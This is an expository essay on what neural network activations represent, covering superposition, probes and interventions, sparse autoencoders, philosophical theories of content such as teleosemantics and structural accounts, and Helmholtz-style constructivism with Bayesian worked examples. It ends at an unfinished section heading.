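# What neural networks represent internally, and what makes an explanation of those internals sound

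## Activations, features and the question of what they are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. The input list might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The output list might hold a score for each of a thousand kinds of object, or for every word that could come next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps by starting from random settings and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Interpretability is the study of what the trained network computes between input and output. Its researchers routinely describe the intermediate numbers as representing things such as an edge, a dog's head, the country France or a square on a game board. These descriptions go well beyond the arithmetic, and it is not obvious what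 would make one true.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding neural networks to their complexity, not to a lack of access. An experimenter can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, but there are a great many of them and they interact.

### One image and one sentence

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that researchers have since examined almost unit by unit. It receives a photograph of a car, for example, as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies a small patch of the image by a fixed set of weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The unit repeats this calculation at every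 position in the image, and its output is large wherever the patch matches its weights. The second layer applies the same calculation to the outputs of the first, and so on through the later layers.

A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. All the activations at a layer, listed together, form an activation vector. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and much of interpretability is geometry in this space.

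In the early layers of InceptionV1, units respond to edges and colour contrasts, and a few layers later to curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a middle-to-late layer that responds to cars. It is weighted towards wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. For a photograph of a car, one can therefore trace the steps from pixels to edges, then to wheels and windows, and then to a unit that responds to the whole car.

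Language models have a different layout. Consider the unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars", one of the items on which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The sentence should continue with "have"; with "The secretary" at the start it would be "has". Llama is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In Llama 3.1 8B that vector is 4,096 numbers long, and 32 layers then work on it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part gives every position a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) does roughly what a layer of units does in a vision network, but works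 on each position alone. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the vector at one position after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ is what attention added and *m*ᵢ is what the MLP added. The running vector *r* is called the residual stream because, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

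*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. In the secretaries example, the network makes its prediction at the position of "cars", so the information that the subject is plural has to get there from "secretaries", and only attention can move it between positions.

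A running sum also has a drawback. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, layer 3's contribution is still in the total at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot pick it out. That paper extends a design in which each part of the network can use the separate outputs of earlier parts, so the standard picture of the residual stream may not fit every future language model.

### Why single units rarely match single concepts

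Some units are harder to interpret than the car unit. Another unit in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether all three share a visual pattern, Olah and colleagues generated an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The image showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes another example, in a model that handles both images and text, where one unit is most active for pictures with squares, circles and the colour pink.

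The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are, on their own, weak evidence of what it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which randomly chosen directions in activation space produced coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as trained units did.

InceptionV1 has a unit dedicated to cars, but in the next layer it spreads the response to cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Training produced this mixing even though the network already had a dedicated car unit, which suggests that mixing brings some benefit.

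There is little reason to ask what a single number in a transformer's residual stream means, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get a network with identical outputs but completely different coordinates. The activations inside an MLP can't be rotated this way, because ReLU or a similar function acts on each number separately, which ties the calculation to those particular axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. According to the paper, a privileged basis makes it possible, but not certain, that units will line up with concepts, and units that do so seem to be rare in large language models.

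Work from 2026 indicates that individual MLP units are more useful for analysis than older work implied. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP units, out of several hundred thousand in Llama 3.1 8B, are enough to control the choice between forms like "have" and "has". These units are inside the MLP, where the axes are privileged, and the same control at the MLP's output took roughly a hundred times as many. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active parts at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the parts they learn each track one existing MLP unit, while the rest cover many interpretable concepts that no single unit matches. All the units in a small set that controls one task could still be polysemantic, because a unit can be decisive for verb agreement and also respond to unrelated things in other sentences.

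### Three properties on two numbers

The leading explanation for mixed units is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties than it has numbers to store them in. A small case shows how this can work at all. Suppose a layer has room for two numbers, and three properties of a photograph matter: whether it contains a car, a dog or a boat. Give each property an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

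- car: (1, 0)
- dog: (−1/2, √3/2)
- boat: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A photograph with only a car produces the activation vector (1, 0). To find out how much of a property is present, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with that property's arrow, multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. This gives 1 for the car, 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2 for the dog, and −1/2 for the boat. The two false readings are called interference. Because both are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero, so the layer recovers the correct values for all three properties (1, 0, 0) from only two numbers.

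The scheme fails when several properties occur together. A car and a dog give the vector (1/2, √3/2), and the readings after the cut-off are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the car and the dog each register at half strength. If all three properties are present, the arrows cancel to give (0, 0), the same vector as for an empty photograph. Shi and colleagues note that no method of reading can separate those two cases. These errors are therefore infrequent only when the properties are rare. If each property occurs independently in 1% of photographs, then about one in a hundred of the photographs that contain any of the three contains more than one.

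Networks learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five properties of unequal importance with two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never gains by storing more properties than it has dimensions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a vector of 4,096 numbers could in principle carry far more than 4,096 properties.

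The toy networks used properties that occur independently, but properties in real data seldom do. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when properties tend to occur together, overlap between their arrows can even help, because much of the interference pushes the reading in the right direction. In the paper's text data, the twelve months fall on a circle.

How much of this carries over to full-sized networks remains open. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes superposition as a hypothesis. It says the same of the underlying assumption that concepts correspond to straight directions in activation space, which holds in many cases but has well-documented exceptions. Mixed units do not prove superposition, because a rotation can also produce them. If two properties lie along directions at right angles to each other, and both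 directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the axes, each unit responds to both properties without any crowding or interference. Shi and colleagues observe that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation.

### Vehicle and content

Most researchers in this field would call the car, the dog and the boat "features", and they would call the three arrows features too. The philosopher Iwan Williams documents the confusion this causes in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but elsewhere they mention "dog related features", which belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions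 and neurons. They acknowledge the problem and offer three working definitions without committing firmly to any. They lean towards defining a feature as any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

Williams's remedy is a distinction that philosophers of mind apply to brains. A representation has a vehicle, the internal item that represents something, and a content, what the vehicle stands for. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In InceptionV1, the car unit is a vehicle, and its content is the presence of a car if the usual description is right. From here on, "feature" means a vehicle, usually a direction in activation space, and never a property of the input. The claim of superposition, that a layer has more features than dimensions, is then about vehicles.

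The distinction between content and vehicle also separates two research questions that are easily confused. The first is what a network represents, for instance whether a language model represents facts about the world or only which words tend to occur together. The second is what in the network carries that content, which could be single units, directions or something more complicated. Answering one question may not answer the other. A third question is what gives a vehicle its content, for example what makes it represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, and philosophers have competing theories about this.

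"Representation" is similarly ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that machine-learning papers often use the word for any intermediate pattern of activations. In the stricter philosophical sense, a representation is an internal state whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide what the system does. The strict sense is the useful one here, because in the loose sense every network represents something by definition.

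### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Three techniques supply most of the evidence about vehicles and contents. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the residual stream whether a word is a noun, the information is there, but the network may not use it. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't recover. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two properties are represented at opposite ends of a single number. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the properties are rare.

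In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation while the network runs to see what changes downstream. Arora and colleagues tested their 200 units by setting the other units to their average values and checking that the model still preferred the correct verb. Unlike a probe, this test gives evidence about whether the model uses those units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features and try to work out what each represents. They don't have to choose a property in advance, as they would with a probe, but they need separate tests to establish that the directions belong to the original network and are not products of the method.

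Suppose a probe finds cars in the activations, switching off the car unit makes the classifier miss cars, and a sparse autoencoder recovers the same direction. There are still two different accounts of what the unit's activation is. It could be a hypothesis, meaning that the network combines ambiguous pixels with what training has built into its weights and arrives at a guess about their cause. Or it could register a pattern that is already present in the image and reliably accompanies cars, which would require no guess. This leaves open whether a network's internals are hypotheses it constructs or structure it detects, and what an explanation of them must show before anyone should believe it.

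## What makes an internal state a representation

A unit's activation has to stand for wheels before it can be either a hypothesis about a wheel or a direct registration of one. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that is highly active for photographs of wheels, and researchers have labelled it a wheel detector. Someone then runs the network on a photograph of a round station clock. The unit is as active as it is for a wheel, and the network labels the picture "car".

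On one description, the unit represents wheels, its activation for the clock is an error, and the fault lies in the unit. On another, it represents round objects, its activation is correct, and the researchers chose the wrong label. The fault then lies in the later layers, which treat roundness as a sign of a car.

### Correlation and the disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a unit represents whatever its activation correlates with. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes neuroscientists working in much this way, looking for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most strongly and selectively. But the same response can fit several descriptions. A natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, but that alone doesn't show whether the area detects scenes, complex pictures or edges. Experimenters narrow the options by taking the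 stimulus apart, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates how much each of several correlated properties helps predict the neuron's activity. The model can only compare properties that researchers include in it.

More data would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a wheel, 20 others show a round clock, and the unit is active for exactly those 120. "Wheel" then matches the unit's activity in 980 photographs, while "wheel or round clock" matches it in all 1,000. If the content is whatever correlates best, the unit represents "wheel or round clock" and has made no error. Adding the cause of any apparent error to the description would explain the error away in the same manner. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after work by Jerry Fodor in 1987.

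Philosophers call a state that can never be wrong a natural sign. Smoke is a sign of fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery describe their survey of about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. The neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that brain activity misrepresents anything. Favela and Machery conclude that neuroscientists use one word for both signs and representations.

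Poldrack argues that researchers can determine what an artificial network represents because they know what they trained it to do. For example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can make a network answer "gibbon". That answer would be correct if its content were "gibbon, or altered panda", but the network was trained to minimise classification error, and by that standard the answer is wrong. This argument works for the network's outputs because every training image came with a correct label. Hidden units have no such labels, and a unit for round objects might reduce classification error about as well as a unit for wheels, so the objective of the whole network does not settle what one of its units represents.

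### Functions from selection and learning

Teleosemantics is the family of theories in which content depends on function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of these theories define a biological part's function as the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so biologists can say that it malfunctions. Similarly, if an internal state has the function of carrying information about wheels, it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

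Two of the theory's founders, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, explain the function differently. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. An animal can acquire such a function within its lifetime, when conditioning recruits the state because of what it indicates. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on its "consumer", the system that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies her idea to monkeys' calls. On this view, the content of a call is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive, whatever prompted the call.

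In the classifier, the consumers of the wheel unit are the units in later layers that receive its output. Suppose its strongest connection leads to a car unit, and training strengthened that connection because it produced correct labels when a wheel was present. The wheel unit's function is then to detect wheels, and its activation for the clock is an error, however often it happens. Suppose instead that the unit also connects to the "clock" output and helped the classifier label clocks during training. Training then preserved its response to both wheels and clocks, so "round object" is the better description. The two cases differ in their weights and training history, which researchers can examine.

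A state's function may still not settle what it represents. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Fodor's later complaint about animals that catch flies. If flies are the only small, dark flying things around, then catching flies and catching small, dark flying things look like the same function. A training set in which the only round objects are wheels creates the same problem. Millikan's appeal to the consumer helps because it directs attention to the property that explains the success. Flies help the animal because they are food, not because they are small and dark. It is less clear how well this carries over to networks, because training only compares outputs with labels, and on such a training set being round predicts the labels as well as being a wheel does.

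Tying content to history also has the strange consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Imagine that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, forms a creature physically identical to a human being. Swampman, as philosophers call it, would behave just like its human double, but it has no history of selection, so on these theories it has no functions and no thoughts about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan and Dretske among the targets of this objection. The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained classifier. The resulting network would label every photograph in the same way, including the clock, yet on these theories its wheel unit would represent nothing. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, weighs this dependence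 on history against the theories' advantage in explaining error.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea also gives history a role but allows more kinds of it. On his account, internal states represent by standing in relations to the world, such as correlation, that the system can use to perform a task. A behaviour counts as a task when a stabilising process, such as natural selection or the individual's own learning, has made the system produce it robustly. Swampman would therefore start to acquire functions as soon as it learned from its successes. Training also stabilises behaviour, and Shea says accounts of this kind apply equally to deep neural networks.

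The accidental classifier would still have no content until someone trained it further. A defender of Shea can accept this, because the trained network's wheel unit helps it label cars for a reason, while the accidental network's unit helps only by luck. Every classifier that people study has a training history, so the objection barely affects the theory's use in interpretability.

### What training on text can supply

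Language models also have a training history, but the function it gives them is less obvious. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection: weight settings that reduce prediction error persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the error concerns only the next token of existing text. A feature that is active whenever a passage is about wheels could represent wheels, or only a pattern in how people use the word "wheel" and its neighbours.

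Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model could at most represent text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands communicate by telegraph, and a super-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal "coconut" to them.

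*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) responds that people today are also causally linked to Aristotle only through texts and testimony. Williams thinks accounts based on correlation still face a problem, because people constantly write about absent, past and imaginary things, which makes the word "wheel" a poor sign that a wheel is nearby.

Another reply disputes the claim that these models only predict text. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that one could be even more reductive and call them mere number crunchers. "Next-token predictor" is a better description because it accounts for what training rewarded, and the paper argues that similar reasoning supports describing the models as doing a little more than prediction. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood, even though selection favoured them for their contribution to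 reproduction. Tracking facts about wheels could likewise be a function of the feature, if that is how the model predicts text.

Pre-training, however, rewards predicting a false sentence in the corpus as much as predicting a true one. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière doubt that a model with only pre-training has functions directed at the world. They suggest that a prompt that sets a task may temporarily give it such functions, because the task adds a standard of correctness beyond predicting the most likely next word. Developers also tune most models on other objectives after pre-training. If the tuning rewards correct answers about wheels, the standard concerns wheels. The same feature could therefore have different content at different stages of training. Where tracking wheels would only be a means to predicting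 text, one has to find out whether the model actually predicts text by tracking wheels.

### Harding's three conditions and their tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns the philosophical requirements for representation into experiments. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Several philosophical accounts, including Shea's, share these conditions, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

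The test for information is a successful probe. Let *Z* be the property, here whether a photograph contains a wheel, and let *h* be the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* at the start and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. If half of the photographs contain a wheel, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits establishes that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

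The experimenter tests whether the network uses information about wheels by ablating it, which means changing the activations so that every plausible probe for wheels becomes less certain while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the network's output gets worse, the network was using that information.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter uses a "correct" intervention (as in "to correct"), shifting the activations for one input so that the probes' readings of *Z* become more accurate, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the original activations misrepresented *Z*. Harding gives the example of the language model BERT classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activations until the probes read "noun" should make BERT more likely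 to classify the sentence as grammatical.

For the clock, the experimenter would lower the evidence for a wheel and check whether the label "car" goes away. But the label would also go away if the unit represented roundness and the mistake happened in later layers. The requirement to leave other properties undisturbed is meant to separate these cases, so the experimenter has to remove "wheel" while preserving "round". This is impossible with a single unit, which has only one number to change, but it may be possible with a whole layer, where other units could respond to spokes or clock hands. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated and no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

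No experimenter can check every plausible probe or control for every other property. Existing methods also have their own limits. Iterative null space projection, for example, repeatedly removes from the activations whatever a linear probe relies on, but a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property, and the removal can disturb other properties. Harding proposes training several probes, controlling for the rival properties that appear in plausible explanations, and comparing the effect of an intervention with that of random changes of the same size. Representation then becomes a matter of degree. The tests also depend on a measure of better and worse outputs, which the researcher supplies by specifying the task. They can reveal an error relative to that task, but they don't explain why that task sets the standard, which teleosemantics is meant to explain.

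*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a network that judges whether things are the same, such as the expressions on two faces. The vehicles it identifies appear only after a rotation of the activation space, and they are generally not individual units. Suppose such a network follows a simple algorithm almost perfectly but gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong answer.

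### Structural accounts

Structure is another candidate, besides information and function, for what gives a vehicle its content. On structural accounts, a set of internal states represents a domain at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The internal relation doesn't have to be spatial. Williams gives the example of place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which is active when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, and on several models of route planning, the brain uses this pattern to find short routes.

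A structural account is hard to apply to a single unit, so one would compare activation vectors for many objects. If the vectors for clocks, plates and cart wheels were equally close to the vector for car wheels, the arrangement would resemble the relations among round shapes. If the vectors for tyres and axles were closer, it would resemble the relations among vehicle parts. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose work Williams discusses, compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of perceived colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, with words for similar colours tending to produce similar activations.

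Structural correspondences are very easy to find. Activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same order as the ages of three people, the sizes of three coins and the populations of three cities. If correspondence were enough for representation, the activations would represent all of these at once. Defenders of the structural account reply that the system must also exploit the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how close the resemblance is. A rat that navigates by an internal map, for example, should take worse routes if the map is distorted. To test this in a network, researchers could distort the arrangement of activations and see whether performance falls. They might also check whether a network with random weights has the same arrangement.

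A language model could match the relations among colours only because it tracks how people use colour words, since that usage may itself mirror those relations. In that case, the model represents facts about text. Williams concludes that models trained on text might represent the world, which is an empirical question, but that the correspondence has to explain success at a task that involves the world. The colour result doesn't show that the correspondence explains such success.

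Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that a scientific model can represent its target as a whole even when most of its components correspond to nothing in it. Lattice models of fluids, for example, reproduce large-scale flow using a grid that no real fluid has. Duede argues that researchers therefore have no general reason to think that a network's units and weights correspond to parts of the target. The car unit in InceptionV1 suggests that some do, but researchers have to establish this case by case.

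"Structural" has a different meaning in the philosophy of science, where structuralists debate whether structure exists in nature or scientists impose it. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) uses these positions in a scheme for classifying neural network representations, although the scheme actually classifies the assumptions that research papers make about them. Culcu classifies papers by whether they treat units and features as things in their own right or merely as nodes in a web of relations, and by whether they treat structure as discovered or as imposed by architecture and training. For discovered structure, Culcu also separates patterns in particular data from abstract mathematical structure. Of five papers, Culcu classed three as "structural idealism", the view that structures are useful human constructs, and none as "structural realism", the view that they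 exist independently in nature.

One person chose and coded the five papers, so the result is weak evidence about the field. Culcu acknowledges this and presents the study mainly as a demonstration of the method. The scheme also does not change the status of the wheel unit, because a researcher's assumptions about structure can be mistaken.

### Judging representational talk by what it explains

Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that to understand representational explanations, we need to know what researchers achieve by describing a system in representational terms, not how to define representation. Richmond's answer is that such descriptions let researchers use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and look for the logical functions that relate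 them. Historians have similarly used the motions of the sun and moon to model the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device. In the classifier, researchers use the fact that cars have wheels to model the causal connection between the wheel unit and the car unit.

On this account, calling something a misrepresentation means that it departs from the causal pattern the model is meant to capture. Richmond considers a fake face that nobody can tell from a real one. Traditional theories have to say whether a brain that classes it as a face has made an error. Richmond would look instead at what the response reveals about the processes behind face perception. The label for the wheel unit would depend on what one wants to explain. If clocks are rare, "wheel" with an occasional error is a simple model that loses little accuracy in explaining why the network labels cars correctly.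 For explaining the network's mistakes, "round object" is more accurate if clocks activate the unit through the same curve-detecting connections as wheels.

This seems to make content depend on the researcher's interests, yet neuroscientists appear to argue about facts, such as whether the fusiform face area represents faces or, more broadly, any objects a person is expert at telling apart. Richmond replies that these are disputes about which tasks the area supports and which models of it are accurate, and that evidence can settle them. For example, activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with both the animal's location and the direction it intends to turn. But it correlates with intention only because the animals tend to move to one side before turning, so location gives the better model.

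The reply is convincing about the accuracy of models, but it still allows two researchers with different aims to assign different contents to the same unit. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of concepts of representation in four fields, recommends that computer scientists keep several such concepts and state which one they are using. The wheel unit's response to the clock would be an error if "represents" means that the network uses the unit to keep track of wheels, but not if it means only that the unit's activity correlates with wheels.

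## The constructivist view that networks form hypotheses

On the constructivist view, a neural network arrives at what its units' activations represent by forming a hypothesis about the cause of its input. The idea comes from the study of human vision. Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, developed its best-known version in the nineteenth century, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the scholar Ibn al-Haytham had the same idea more than 800 years earlier.

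### Unconscious inference

In the 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz argued that sensations are signs of things, not images of them. A blow to the eye produces a sensation of light, as a lamp does, so a person can't tell the cause from the sensation alone. People learn to read these signs from experience, much as children learn what words mean without remembering the examples they learned from. Helmholtz called this unconscious inference and described it as an argument with two premises. The major premise is a rule formed from many past experiences that the person has forgotten, and the minor premise is the new sense impression.

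The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes his example of someone who puts two fingers on a table, feels a grain of sand under each, and supposes that there are two grains. If the person presses the fingers together with one grain between them, the sensations of touch may be the same, but the person supposes that there is only one grain. The difference comes from knowing where the fingers are.

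The psychologist Richard Gregory built on this idea to claim that perceptions are hypotheses. His *Perceptions as hypotheses* (1980) compares the senses to instruments such as radio telescopes, whose signals must be processed using assumptions before they become useful data. Like hypotheses, perceptions also go beyond the data. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) notes that the eyes cannot signal whether an object is hard, hot or edible.

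Gregory's main illustration is the inside of a mask, which looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards. Shading and the difference between the two eyes' views indicate that the mask is hollow, but most viewers have to come within about a metre before they see the hollow. The illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, which suggests that knowledge of faces contributes to it. It also persists in people who know that the mask is hollow, so Gregory concluded that the knowledge used in perception is largely separate from conscious knowledge. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow did not accept Gregory's explanation and preferred to explain the illusion by redundancies in the signals from the eyes.

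The general argument for the constructivist view starts from the fact that one image is compatible with many scenes. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2011) gives the example of a curved line that could come from a sharply curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter cylinder seen from lower down, or a concave surface. Yet people see one definite shape and are usually right, so something besides the image must favour that shape. Constructivists say it is knowledge of which scenes are common and how scenes produce images.

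### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes this combination of evidence and prior knowledge exact. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

*P*(*h* | *e*) = *P*(*e* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*e*)

*P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. *P*(*e* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *P*(*e*) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, *P*(*h* | *e*), is the posterior.

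Suppose a photograph of a pavement contains a dark patch, which is either a shadow or dark paint. In photographs of this kind, 30% of dark patches are shadows and 70% are paint. The patch has a blurred edge, which 80% of shadows have but only 10% of painted patches. Then

*P*(shadow | blurred) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Taking the blurred edge into account changes the better guess from paint to shadow. A sharp edge would have lowered the probability of a shadow to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. If the photograph were so grainy that every edge looked blurred, the edge would provide no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.3. As Kersten and colleagues explain, the less reliable the image, the more the prior determines what one sees.

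The best decision also depends on how bad each mistake is. If mistaking paint for a shadow is four times as bad as the opposite mistake, it is better to treat the patch as paint, even though it has a 0.77 probability of being a shadow. Holding a hypothesis with that probability is therefore different from deciding to call the patch a shadow, and a classifier's final label shows only the decision.

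Bayes' rule also doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. The patch might be a hole, but the calculation cannot yield that answer unless "hole" was already on the list. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as a serious gap because, in its view, unconscious inference mainly serves to generate hypotheses, including unexpected ones.

### How networks came to embody the idea

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, describes an early network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski designed in 1983 to perform Bayesian inference. Each unit stands for a proposition, such as "this patch is a shadow", and is either on (true) or off (false). The probability that it is on is

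*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where *x* is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant called the bias. Bayes' rule can be written in the same form. Take a shadow unit with a single input, which is 1 for a blurred edge and 0 for a sharp one. With a bias of −2.35 and a weight of 3.58, the unit is on with probability 0.77 for a blurred edge and 0.09 for a sharp one, as Bayes' rule requires. In the full network, many such units influence one another. They keep updating until the network settles, usually into a combination of hypotheses that fits both the input and itself.

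Settling takes many steps. The Helmholtz machine, which Hinton, Peter Dayan and others introduced in 1995, avoids settling by dividing the work between two sets of connections. *Varieties of Helmholtz machine* (Dayan and Hinton, 1996) describes top-down connections that build a probability model of the input, called the generative model, and bottom-up connections that build its inverse, called the recognition model. Given "shadow", the generative model produces a picture of a dark patch with a blurred edge. The recognition model takes such a picture and produces "shadow".

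The recognition and generative connections train each other in two phases, which Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) call "wake" and "sleep" in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*. In the wake phase, the network receives a real picture, the recognition connections activate some hidden units, and the generative connections change so that those units would be more likely to reproduce the picture. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce a new picture. Because the hidden units that produced it are known, the recognition connections can learn to recover them. Neither phase needs labelled pictures.

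Predictive processing is a theory of the brain in which signals travel in both directions during perception itself. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the prediction error travels upwards, where it changes the hypothesis behind the prediction. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a small network of this kind on patches of natural images. Its lower level came to respond to edges and bars, and its upper level to larger combinations of them.

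An error changes the hypothesis more when the input is more precise relative to the prediction, where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose a higher level predicts that a patch has a brightness of 40, with precision 1, and the input indicates 60, with precision 3. The new estimate is the weighted average, (1 × 40 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 55. If the picture were foggy and the input's precision fell to 1, the estimate would be 50, closer to the prediction.

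InceptionV1 has no top-down connections, and neither does a transformer while it computes a single next token. Activations pass from earlier layers to later ones and the calculation stops. If such networks infer anything, it has to be by amortised inference, in which training does the costly work once and builds the answers to many inference problems into one forward pass. (The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years of its use.)

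The shadow unit shows how this can happen. Suppose someone trains it on many labelled patches with the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. The average loss is lowest when the unit's output for blurred edges equals the proportion of blurred patches that are shadows, and likewise for sharp edges. Training therefore moves the bias and weight towards −2.35 and 3.58. The trained unit gives the Bayesian answer in one step, without anyone having to supply the prior or the likelihoods.

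The shortcut becomes inaccurate when the proportion of dark patches that are shadows changes. On a sunny day, shadows might make up 60% of dark patches, and Bayes' rule would then give 0.92 for a blurred edge. The trained unit would still give 0.77 unless it was retrained or had another input that indicated the weather.

### Whether a forward pass is an inference

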